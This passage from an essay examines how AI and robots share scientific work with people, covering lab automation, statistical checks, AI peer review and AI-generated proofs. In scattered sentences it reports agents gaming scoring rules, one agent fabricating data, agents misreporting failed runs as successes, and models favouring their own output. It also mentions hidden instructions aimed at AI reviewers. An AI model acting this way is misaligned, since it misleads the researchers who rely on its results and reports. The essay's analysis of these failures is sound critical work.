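| Analysing results and forming new hypotheses | GPT-5 |
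| Suggesting new ingredients | GPT-5 |
| Finding and buying those ingredients | People |
| Improving the cell extract and the DNA | People |
| Retesting the best mixtures in tubes | People |

The first round shows why the preparation took skill. GPT-5 noted that results for identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredients by hand, diluted some so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and changed others that had been forming solid particles. The typical variation fell to 17%. Without that work, GPT-5 would have had much noisier data to learn from.

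It is hard to say how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but by then people had improved the DNA and the cell extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the paper that described the previous record. To isolate GPT-5's contribution, someone would have to give the same robots and ingredients to human scientists or to a conventional optimisation program. The result may also not extend to many other proteins. When the team used one of the new mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard gel.

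Only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws, including one where a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that humans still had to oversee protocol improvements and the handling of ingredients.

The A-Lab at Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, divides the work in a similar way. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that work through the night and send an alert when a rack jams or a sample spills. A graduate student can then log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the fault. The A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people refine the machines and decide what to test. Robots' ability to recover from faults is still immature, according to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific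 discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026).

A laboratory can't assume that an agent with good scientific knowledge will handle equipment well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study of agents that operated atomic force microscopes, which map surfaces with a fine probe. Agents that did well on questions about the field were not reliably competent in the laboratory. Tests in simulated laboratories are also limited evidence of practical competence. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) wrote correct protocols on the first attempt 97% of the time in simulation, but that figure doesn't show how it would handle physical problems such as a spill.

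Sometimes AI designs an experiment and people build it. Programs from Krenn's research group have found arrangements for producing quantum entanglement, and designs for gravitational-wave detectors, that no physicist had managed to find. Physicists have built many of the group's machine-designed experiments. Krenn and Champion report that it usually takes people weeks to understand why a design works. Better robots could take over the construction, but people would still want to understand the designs.

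### Animals, patients, field sites and communities

The best-known AI-generated hypotheses in medicine have so far undergone only some of the testing needed before they can be used to treat patients. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* lists three laboratory tests of hypotheses from Google's Co-Scientist. Researchers tested its suggested leukaemia drugs on cells and its suggested targets for treating liver scarring on organoids, small pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory. In the third test, Co-Scientist proposed an explanation for how bacteria share antibiotic resistance that scientists at Imperial College had already found but not published. Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse, has also suggested treatments, but Nature Asia reports that these would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

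Robots help least in those later stages. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev and colleagues point out that a clinical trial needs volunteers, and that doctors may assign treatments at random only when experts are genuinely unsure which is better. A treatment for a chronic disease can take years to assess. A drought-resistant crop has to grow for one or more seasons in several climates, even if AI chose its genes quickly.

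A slow experiment doesn't necessarily need a person. Sensors can record much of what happens as a crop grows, for example. People are needed for other reasons. One is performance, because nurses and animal technicians provide care that robots can't yet match. Another is authority, because patients who consent to a trial and committees that approve an animal study want people they can question and hold to account. Tomašev and colleagues would let AI check simple, low-risk studies against ethical rules but leave the sensitive judgements to human committees.

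Some communities take part in few trials because they distrust medical research or live far from where it happens. AI can search health records for eligible patients, but those patients still have to agree to take part. A local doctor they already know may persuade them when an automated message would not.

### When ideas are cheap, access and data become scarce

Tomašev and colleagues expect hypotheses to be much easier to generate than to test. AI can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but people or robots still have to make a crystal to confirm that it can exist and has useful properties. In medicine, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computational design. Tests may also require naturally rare materials or, in particle physics, time on a machine that thousands of scientists already want to use.

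Better targeting of treatments could make trial patients even scarcer. Suppose a trial of one drug for everyone with a disease needs 400 patients. If AI divides the disease into five types and proposes a drug for each, five trials of the same size would need 2,000. A better-matched drug may have a larger effect, which is easier to detect, and doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. The five trials would then need 500 patients in total, still more than the original trial, and each could recruit only patients with the right type.

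Original data are scarce for a different reason: their owners often keep them private. An AI system with access only to published research may propose an experiment that a drug company has already tried without success. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both want better access to negative and unpublished results. Hospital records are harder to share because privacy law restricts who can see them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside AI system could send its question to the hospital, whose staff or agents would analyse the records and return only the result.

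In December 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The future of the scientist in a world with advanced AI* that he expected AI to do most of the modelling and statistics, while people gathered the data, did the laboratory work and negotiated access to data with companies or tax authorities. In economics, access to a new and interesting source of data was already becoming the scarce input for a good paper.

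Cowen's forecast about laboratory work already looks too broad, since Ginkgo's robots did nearly all the dispensing and measuring. His forecast about access looks more likely to hold, because a company that hands over confidential records wants a promise from someone it can sue or refuse to deal with again. AI might draft the contract, as Cowen expected, but a person or an institution has to be accountable for it. As with setting research priorities, that may not take many people.

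### Could robots and simulations end the scarcity?

The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and robotic laboratories could similarly reduce the cost of other routine measurements. Companies already sell experiments as a service, so an agent can order them without owning equipment. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, King's group has added language models to its robot scientist Eve. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the new system generates questions about yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results.

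Robots can only speed up the parts of a project that they do. Suppose a medical project takes ten months of design and analysis, ten months of laboratory work and 40 months of following patients. If AI reduced the design and analysis time to almost nothing, the project would take about 50 months instead of 60. If robots also made the laboratory work 100 times as fast, it would take just over 40. A materials project with no patients to follow would speed up far more, so the case for robots is strongest in fields where most delays come from waiting for laboratory staff and equipment.

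Simulation could reduce the number of physical tests. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a simulation selects nine of those ten along with 10% of the rest. The laboratory would then have 108 candidates to test instead of 1,000, and one in 12 would work instead of one in 100. It would still have to run those 108 tests, and it would not know that the simulation had rejected a drug that works.

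Simulations are also only approximations, so an agent that searches for the best simulated result may find a design that exploits an error in the simulator, much as Anthropic's agents exploited the scoring rule. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations as filters, not as replacements for experiments. Existing health records show which patients recovered, but doctors may have given a drug mainly to those who were less ill, so without further assumptions the records can't show that the drug caused the recovery.

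The argument that people's role is temporary is strong for routine handling, where they may be needed only until robots become reliable and cheap enough. It is weaker for work with patients and private data. Even if access to these remains scarce, scarcity alone is not a reason to employ people, because AI could also manage scarce access, as it could with the queue for a telescope.

### What to hand over, and signs of doing it too early

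The right division of work depends on what the experiment touches:

| Kind of work | What AI and robots can take on | What people should keep | What would end the human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Designing, running and analysing experiments | Building the score, reading the winning methods and testing them in real use | AI does these jobs at least as well, including finding cheats that someone has planted |
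| Standard laboratory | Designing routine experiments, dispensing and measuring | Preparing materials, fixing faults and approving risky steps | Robots do the physical work reliably for less than people cost, and AI judges risks at least as well |
| Animals, patients, field sites and communities | Searching records, drafting protocols and analysing data | Care, consent, ethical approval and agreements about access | Better robots could end some hands-on care, but authority would pass to AI only if the people affected accepted it |

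A laboratory can hand over work to AI gradually. Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent choose measurements and interpret the data within limits that people set, but required authorisation for any operation that changed the state of the equipment. The agent flagged failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants (chemicals that take electrons from others). Its ranking matched that of a conventional analysis program, and chemists confirmed its readings. A laboratory could start with the same rule and also require human approval before an agent uses up an irreplaceable sample.

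The A-Lab's early work shows the risk of too little human checking. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the robotic laboratory had made dozens of new materials on its own. Outside researchers then questioned whether the X-ray data identified the materials correctly and whether the materials were new. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged both concerns in *Author Correction*. The criticism prompted a manual re-analysis of the data, which confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The correction also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily new to science.

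Several other signs suggest that a laboratory has removed a person too early:

- Scores keep rising, but the methods fail on new data or different equipment.
- Nobody can tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because a machine jammed.
- Staff can't trace a surprising result back to a particular sample and calibration. One false reading can mislead an agent through many later rounds.
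- People rubber-stamp the agent's requests.
- Patients or data owners with a complaint can't find anyone who has the power to stop the work.

A laboratory can check for the first three problems by having someone repeat a random sample of experiments by hand, including some that the agent recorded as failures. If one result in ten were doubtful, as at the A-Lab, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one doubtful result. Repeating 20 experiments takes much less time than an agent will waste if it plans its next thousand from a false result.

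## Checking results and selecting the important ones

Checking whether a result is correct and judging whether it deserves attention are different tasks, although journals ask the same reviewers to do both. A proof that some 40-digit number isn't prime can be flawless and interest nobody. A report that a cheap drug halves deaths from sepsis deserves attention at once, even though it may be wrong. Important results also need the most careful checking, because people act on them.

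### What a formal proof settles

In mathematics, a formal proof settles correctness almost completely. A program such as Lean checks every step, so the check doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention or the author's reputation. Someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof, but still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, because the program can't check whether these express what the mathematician meant.

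Suppose an AI agent tries to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A correct formal statement is that for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the agent leaves out "larger than n", the statement becomes trivial, because p = 3 always works. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, would accept the proof, but the twin prime conjecture would still be open. A mathematician can spot the omission in a one-line statement far more easily than a gap in a long argument.

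Empirical science has no equivalent, because its claims go beyond the data. A computer can rerun an analysis and confirm that the numbers in a table match the text. It can't tell from a data file alone that a thermometer was faulty, that the sickest patients dropped out, or that an effect in mice won't appear in people. The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials was about how to interpret the X-ray data, and rerunning the software could not have settled it. Scientists therefore combine several imperfect checks and accept that all of them will miss some errors.

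### A thousand agents and one dataset

Selective reporting, a long-standing source of error, becomes much worse when AI makes studies easy to run. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each test one hypothesis on the same open dataset of health records, and every hypothesis is false. At the 5% significance level, each false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, so about 50 agents will find an effect even if none makes a mistake. If only those 50 write papers, readers will see 50 positive results and no sign that they are false.

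Testing on held-out data removes most of these false positives. Before the agents start, someone withholds a random part of the records from them. Each of the 50 successful agents then tests its result once on those records. Again, 5% pass by chance, which leaves two or three.

Real batches of hypotheses include some true ones, and a held-out test also loses a few of those. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 are true, and each test detects a true effect 80% of the time:

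| Stage | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| After the first test | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| After the held-out test | 64 | about 2 | 3% |

This assumes that each agent runs only one analysis, but an agent can easily try 20 by changing which patients to include or which outcome to measure. If the 20 were independent, a false hypothesis would have a 64% chance of passing at least one, and about 640 of the original 1,000 would succeed. Preregistration prevents this by requiring the agent to record its hypothesis and exact method of analysis in a public register before it sees the data, so it can't choose the method that happens to work. Readers can also see from the register that 1,000 agents tried, and so can tell that chance alone would produce about 50 successes.

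Preregistration is hard to enforce on open data, because an agent may have looked at the records before registering or been trained on them. It works best when combined with held-out data that nobody has seen.

It also helps readers notice when an agent changes its goal. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for research with geographical data. In a project on hollows in the North Dakota landscape, the agent set a target of more than 0.40 for how well its predictions matched satellite observations of surface water. The predictions scored 0.16 on one set of observations and 0.25 on another, and the agent then rebuilt the paper around three other findings. Those findings may be sound, but a reader who knows about the target will treat them as ideas that still need testing.

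Held-out data from the same source as the original data have the same faults, such as doctors having given a drug mainly to healthier patients. A stronger test also changes the circumstances. Chen and colleagues had agents train faults out of language models, then tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods still worked in all three tests. Held-out data also become less reliable with use, because an agent that can submit repeatedly will learn what passes. Some of Anthropic's agents did this by working out the answers from their scores.

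### How AI reviewers compare with human ones

In peer review, researchers in the same field read a manuscript, list its faults and advise on whether to publish it. A small comparison makes AI look lenient at this. Zhou and colleagues asked six experts and three AI models to score three of NORA's manuscripts from 1 to 10:

| Average score | Six experts | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 5.2 | 8.2 |
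| Writing | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Code | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| All seven criteria | 6.01 | 7.73 |

At least one of the manuscripts had a serious flaw. In a study of how high the ground floors of houses stand in a flood-prone New Jersey town, NORA used an incomplete map of the buildings, which affected every later figure. The experts gave this manuscript 4.7 for rigour and the models gave it 8.0. But the experts also disagreed with one another. One expert's scores averaged 8.2 across the three manuscripts, higher than the models' average, and another's averaged 4.6. With so few experts, the size of the gap between expert and model scores depends heavily on who took part.

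AI does much better in studies that judge its criticisms instead of its scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important. One reason may be that the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged nearly nine and weren't told to keep only their best.

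*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard study in which Gary King and Steven Worthington compared Claude Opus 4.8 with human experts at reviewing 124 unpublished manuscripts. Although the experts were well paid, an AI judge from another company preferred Claude's reviews in the large majority of cases, as did three former journal editors, who each compared ten pairs. Claude's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the experts' reviews. Results from journals are more mixed. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers of 119 manuscripts raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human ones on five of seven criteria.

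AI can be good at finding faults and still bad at judging how much they matter. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes two models that, when given only the text, gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances. Human averages for the three groups were 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8. *PRISM* (2026) reports that AI's written criticisms were also much the same whether a paper was later accepted or rejected. Human reviewers have a built-in advantage in such comparisons because editors base their decisions on human reviews, but scores that barely differ still don't help an editor choose which papers to publish.

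### Whether more AI checkers would help

The main argument for using AI to check results is that it can read material that human reviewers don't have the patience for. Half the papers in the study by Kim and colleagues came with 18 or more files of code, and few volunteer reviewers would read them all. One AI reviewer read the code behind a chemistry method and found that a central calculation could crash when its inputs became too similar. AI can check the code for every paper, as often as anyone wants. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

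The argument against relying on AI checkers is that they add little if they have the same blind spots as the author. Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 100 errors. AI checkers can't detect 30 of them, and each check catches 80% of the detectable errors that remain. One check leaves 44 errors, three leave about 31, and further checks can never bring the total below 30. If a person caught only half of the errors left after the first check, 22 would remain. Adding a mediocre checker with different weaknesses can therefore remove more errors than adding any number of good checkers that share the same weaknesses.

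Nobody knows how many errors are invisible to AI in this way. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms and pairs of human reviewers in only 3%, even though the three AI models came from different companies. A second AI reviewer therefore usually adds less variety than a second person. The overlap doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, since two excellent reviewers would also find the same real faults.

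Some actual failures fit the worry better. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AGON*, built a research system in which separate AI agents plan experiments, run them and audit the results. In one robotics project, the robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, yet the system recorded every attempt as completed normally. In another case, a programming error made a search expand its worst options first, and the system invented a plausible explanation for the poor results without looking for the error. Sun and colleagues conclude that human judgement is irreplaceable for now. But in a case study that AGON itself wrote, an auditor passed an experiment whose results files were empty, while a single AI model spotted the problem immediately when the researchers gave it a fresh copy. A checker that hasn't seen the project before may sometimes be a cheaper fix than a human scientist.

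Deliberate fraud is even harder to catch. Sun and colleagues cite *BadScientist*, a study in which an agent fabricated data and embellished the results. Panels of AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers that used the agent's most successful strategy. Adding an integrity check raised acceptance from 37% to 58%, because reviewers noted signs of fabrication but recommended the papers anyway. People don't reliably catch fraud either. The materials-discovery paper circulated for six months before MIT disowned it. Evidence the author doesn't control, such as the original instrument files or a repeat of the experiment elsewhere, exposes fraud most reliably.

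### Picking out the results that matter

Once results have passed their checks, someone has to choose the few that others should read. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested something close to this in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded their output by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of those standards on average.

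GPT-6 Astra made an error that involved both correctness and importance. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who looked at a few of the empty answers would probably have fixed the limit and rerun the experiment.

Epoch published another round of tests in November, with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two had roughly equal scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, models struggled to pick out the key findings, relied on their first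 attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

What counts as a key finding at Epoch partly reflects its staff's taste, so a model that fails there might suit another organisation, but a model that prefers its own work is a problem anywhere. *LLM-REVal* (2025) also found that AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human ones. On the 15 pairs of papers where AI reviewers most favoured the AI-written one, people chose the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. Better models may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work. If AI writes most papers and also decides which ones people see, people might never see unusual human work, even if nobody has rejected it.

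AI also has trouble telling good papers from outstanding ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares three models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The models' ratings broadly matched the conference's acceptance decisions, but no model reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers that earned a talk and those that earned only a poster. In an interview from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), a researcher likewise says AI is best at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check and weaker at judging novelty and significance.

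However, human selection is inconsistent, which makes it a low standard for models to meet. Kim and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A model that disagrees with one committee's choice may be doing no worse than a second committee would.

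Some of that disagreement comes from readers' different interests rather than from error. A hospital pharmacist and a theorist can both be right about which of ten correct papers matters most to them. AI could learn each reader's interests and choose papers accordingly, which would reduce the need for a single ranking. But a field still needs some results that everyone knows about. Choosing those involves a value judgement as well as a prediction, so better predictions alone wouldn't end the human role.

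### When submissions triple

Journals have to check results and select the important ones with a limited supply of reviewers. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) gives the example of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives as many in 19. At that rate it would get about 9,600 a year, and someone who read two a week would see about 1% of them.

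Worse reviewing encourages more submissions, in what the essay calls the "review death spiral". Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at each journal. An author who tries five journals will get it accepted 41% of the time. If hurried reviewers let the chance at each journal rise to 20%, that figure rises to 67%, which encourages authors to submit more weak papers and makes reviewers even busier. The journal has announced a limit on submissions per author, which slows the spiral but also restricts a productive group with good results.

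AI reviews add capacity to peer review. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence produced them for all 22,977 submissions to its 2026 main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in a survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. But 49% of the respondents who helped run the review process agreed that the AI had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

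Authors who know which AI system will review their paper can revise it until the system approves. Sun and colleagues had an agent rewrite a paper to score well with AI reviewers. Models from several companies gave the draft high scores, although its abstract began "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted," and struck human readers as absurd. Authors can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a manuscript. A journal should therefore use AI to find specific faults that an editor can confirm, and give little weight to the AI's overall score.

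### Where to spend human attention

Machine checks are cheap enough to run on everything. They can rerun the code, recompute the statistics, confirm that cited papers exist and support the claim, and compare the finished paper with its registered plan. Human attention is scarce, so it should go where it prevents the most damage. The value of a human check is roughly the chance that the claim is wrong, times the cost if it is, times the chance that the person will notice. Here are three claims that have already passed the machine checks, with invented figures. A human check costs $5,000 and catches half of the errors:

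| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost if it is wrong | Value of a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data-cleaning method is slightly faster than another | 20% | $2,000 | $200 |
| A new catalyst works well enough to build next year's projects on | 10% | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| A dose is safe for a first trial in people | 2% | $20 million | $200,000 |

People should give the most attention to the claims least likely to be wrong and spend no time on those most likely to be wrong. A laboratory that sends people the results the AI is least sure about would do the opposite. It would also miss errors in results the AI is confident about, so people should check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, even when those claims have passed every machine check.

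Scientists should also make checks that the AI hasn't made. If they read its review first, they will tend to check the same things it did. It is better to start from the raw data, watch a few of the robot's videos or ask a colleague to repeat the key measurement, and only then compare their findings with the AI's.

The reason to keep people in checking is to catch more errors, and a laboratory can measure whether they do by planting some. Suppose it hides 40 errors in copies of finished papers, including swapped labels, a missing control group and an outcome chosen after the data came in. If AI alone finds 30 and AI with a person finds 37, the person is worth keeping for high-stakes claims. If both find 36, and the scores stay that close with new kinds of error, the laboratory can stop paying for the second check, though someone will still have to be responsible for any errors that both would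 have missed.

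## Turning correct answers into human understanding

People may be unable to explain why a result is true even after it has passed every check. How much that matters depends on what science is for. If science progresses by accumulating knowledge, a result counts fully as progress once someone verifies it. Heidari and Mohseni instead measure progress by understanding, so they consider a verified finding only potential progress until people can explain it, criticise it and build on it.

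Many mathematicians already saw understanding as part of their work. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recalls William Thurston's 1994 argument that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that the reliability of mathematics doesn't come mainly from formal checking. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a 2026 statement of mathematicians' shared values, says that proofs provide both the highest degree of certainty and understanding. Usually one proof provided both, but in November 2026 a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics provided certainty without understanding.

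### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all those other points have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line. If they do, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x.

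On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the Lean at one line a second, day and night, would take about 200 days. The note leaves out the argument because, Fukui explains, Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that a version in ordinary language would be 60,000 pages long.

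People had contributed at several points. Alpöge set out to adapt a method that had worked on a simpler, related problem, although Claude proposed the decisive choice. Other mathematicians had written the formal statement of the hypothesis years earlier. One early version depended on the value Lean assigns to the zeta function at s = 1, where the function is actually undefined. If Lean had assigned zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians showed the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

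Dozens of people then rebuilt the proof on their own machines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the agreed statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran some of these checks, but the checkers determined the results.

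So the hypothesis was a verified finding within a day. It was much harder to say why it was true. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Take a sum over the primes up to x and subtract its expected size. For suitable combinations of such sums, the excess is never much more than √x anywhere in certain long stretches of numbers, such as 10,000 to 1,000,000. These stretches can start as far out as anyone likes.
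2. A zero to the right of the line would push the excess above that limit somewhere in those stretches, so there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Mathematicians understand the last two steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the limit on the excess, which the proof obtains from chains of about √x "theta lifts", a construction from advanced number theory.

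The first accounts for human readers stop at that same step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to 13 further claims but proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a formal proof of only 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) used this work to give a short derivation, but it still leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved.

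Mathematicians clearly want to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three of them have proposed an open collaboration to write a human-readable version, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of people crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

A proof that people can read may be wrong. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result, written without AI by Alessandro Masullo. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

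### A spanning tree algorithm that people can read

Three days after the Riemann release, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved an old problem in computer science in a form that people could follow. Suppose a company wants to connect 1,000 villages by cable and knows the cost of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a method that finds this tree by making random choices, in time proportional to the number of possible links. Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm is as fast but makes no random choices.

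According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's November 2026 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three credit the main ideas entirely to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Others could then use the result, and *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related problem, cited it before the end of the month.

Simplifying an AI's result can take a good deal of work. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), which concerns a different question about spanning trees, started from an algorithm and a hardness result that Claude Opus 5.5 had found. The authors replaced the algorithm's way of breaking up the network with a simpler one, swapped one subroutine for another, and connected the hardness result to earlier research. They also checked everything and took responsibility for it. A tidy proof usually leaves out how anyone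 would have thought of it, so a reader can follow every step and still not know how to find the next such idea.

Understanding an AI's result can also lead to a better one. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) studies how much information it takes to prove that a particular cut dividing a network in two has the smallest possible total weight. GPT-6 Astra extended the author's proof from a special case to all networks, and in doing so developed a short certificate for a related problem. The author saw that this certificate might fit into an existing framework and suggested trying it, and Astra then found a much stronger result. Someone who had only checked that the first proof was correct would probably have stopped at that proof.

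The same thing happened on a larger scale with an earlier result about the zeta function. In August 2026, Claude showed that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning they are not repeated roots. Anthropic had two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, study the work and how it related to earlier research. Three weeks after the announcement, Youness Lamzouri was due to explain it to a general mathematical audience in Bonn. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof that Lamzouri posted in September and a slightly stronger result that another mathematician posted in October.

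### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, mathematicians argued for the first time about a proof they couldn't read in full. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken imagined the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. They drew up a finite list of arrangements of regions, and every such map had to contain at least one arrangement from the list. A computer then confirmed that each arrangement could be replaced by something smaller to give a map that still needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

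Nobody could check all the cases by hand, and philosophers and mathematicians debated whether this was a proof or something closer to an experiment. Other mathematicians found a simpler computer proof in 1997, and Georges Gonthier completed a fully formal proof in 2005. Heidari and Mohseni think the original proof gained acceptance partly because people had designed the strategy and could understand both it and the program. They warn that an AI's proof may come with no strategy that any person understands.

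The Riemann proof is not quite that extreme, because Alpöge chose the general approach and others could map its structure almost at once. But people can't yet explain its main new idea. The unexplained part of the four-colour proof was a long list of similar cases, which people lacked only the patience to read and would probably have learned little from.

### What counts as understanding

Heidari and Mohseni think scientists should hand a task over to AI only if people in the field can still make sense of the results, argue for them and challenge them on their own, and will keep the skills this takes. They divide this into three abilities. Comprehension means explaining a claim and its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment means challenging the claim and rejecting it if necessary. Retained capability means continuing to do such work without depending wholly on a particular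 AI system.

No single person needs all three. Fukui notes that the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about 100 authors, and no referee ever read the whole of it. Heidari and Mohseni would accept that, provided that people between them grasp all the parts and pass their understanding on. By their standard, the three mathematical results come out like this:

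| Ability | Four-colour theorem in 1976 | Riemann hypothesis in early December 2026 | Spanning tree algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | People could explain the strategy but not go through every case | People can explain the overall structure but not the central estimate | People can explain the simplified argument |
| Critical assessment | People could examine the strategy and the program | People can examine the statement and repeat the checks, but can't yet criticise the main idea | People can examine every step |
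| Retained capability | People needed a computer for the cases | Nobody has yet reproduced the whole argument without the formal proof | People can reuse the argument, but may not be able to find similar ideas without AI |

Reading an explanation and agreeing with it is a poor test of any of these abilities. Heidari and Mohseni would test them on occasions when scientists already have to answer questions, such as talks, examinations and replies to reviewers. A seminar could give the speaker altered versions of the theorem, some true and some false, and ask which still hold. For example, a method for finding the cheapest tree also finds the most expensive one if you reverse the sign of every cost, but it generally fails if each cable carries signals in only one direction. Specialists would need harder questions. In a laboratory, staff who say they understand why a drug works could write down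 which patients it won't help before anyone looks at the data.

Formalising an argument can be a test too. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, thought he had proved that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted it and advised him to write the proof in Lean. To do so, he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and Fukui, not Lean, noticed that he had never proved it. He had assumed that a formula which isn't a perfect square can't take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

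### Four rules for results that nobody can explain

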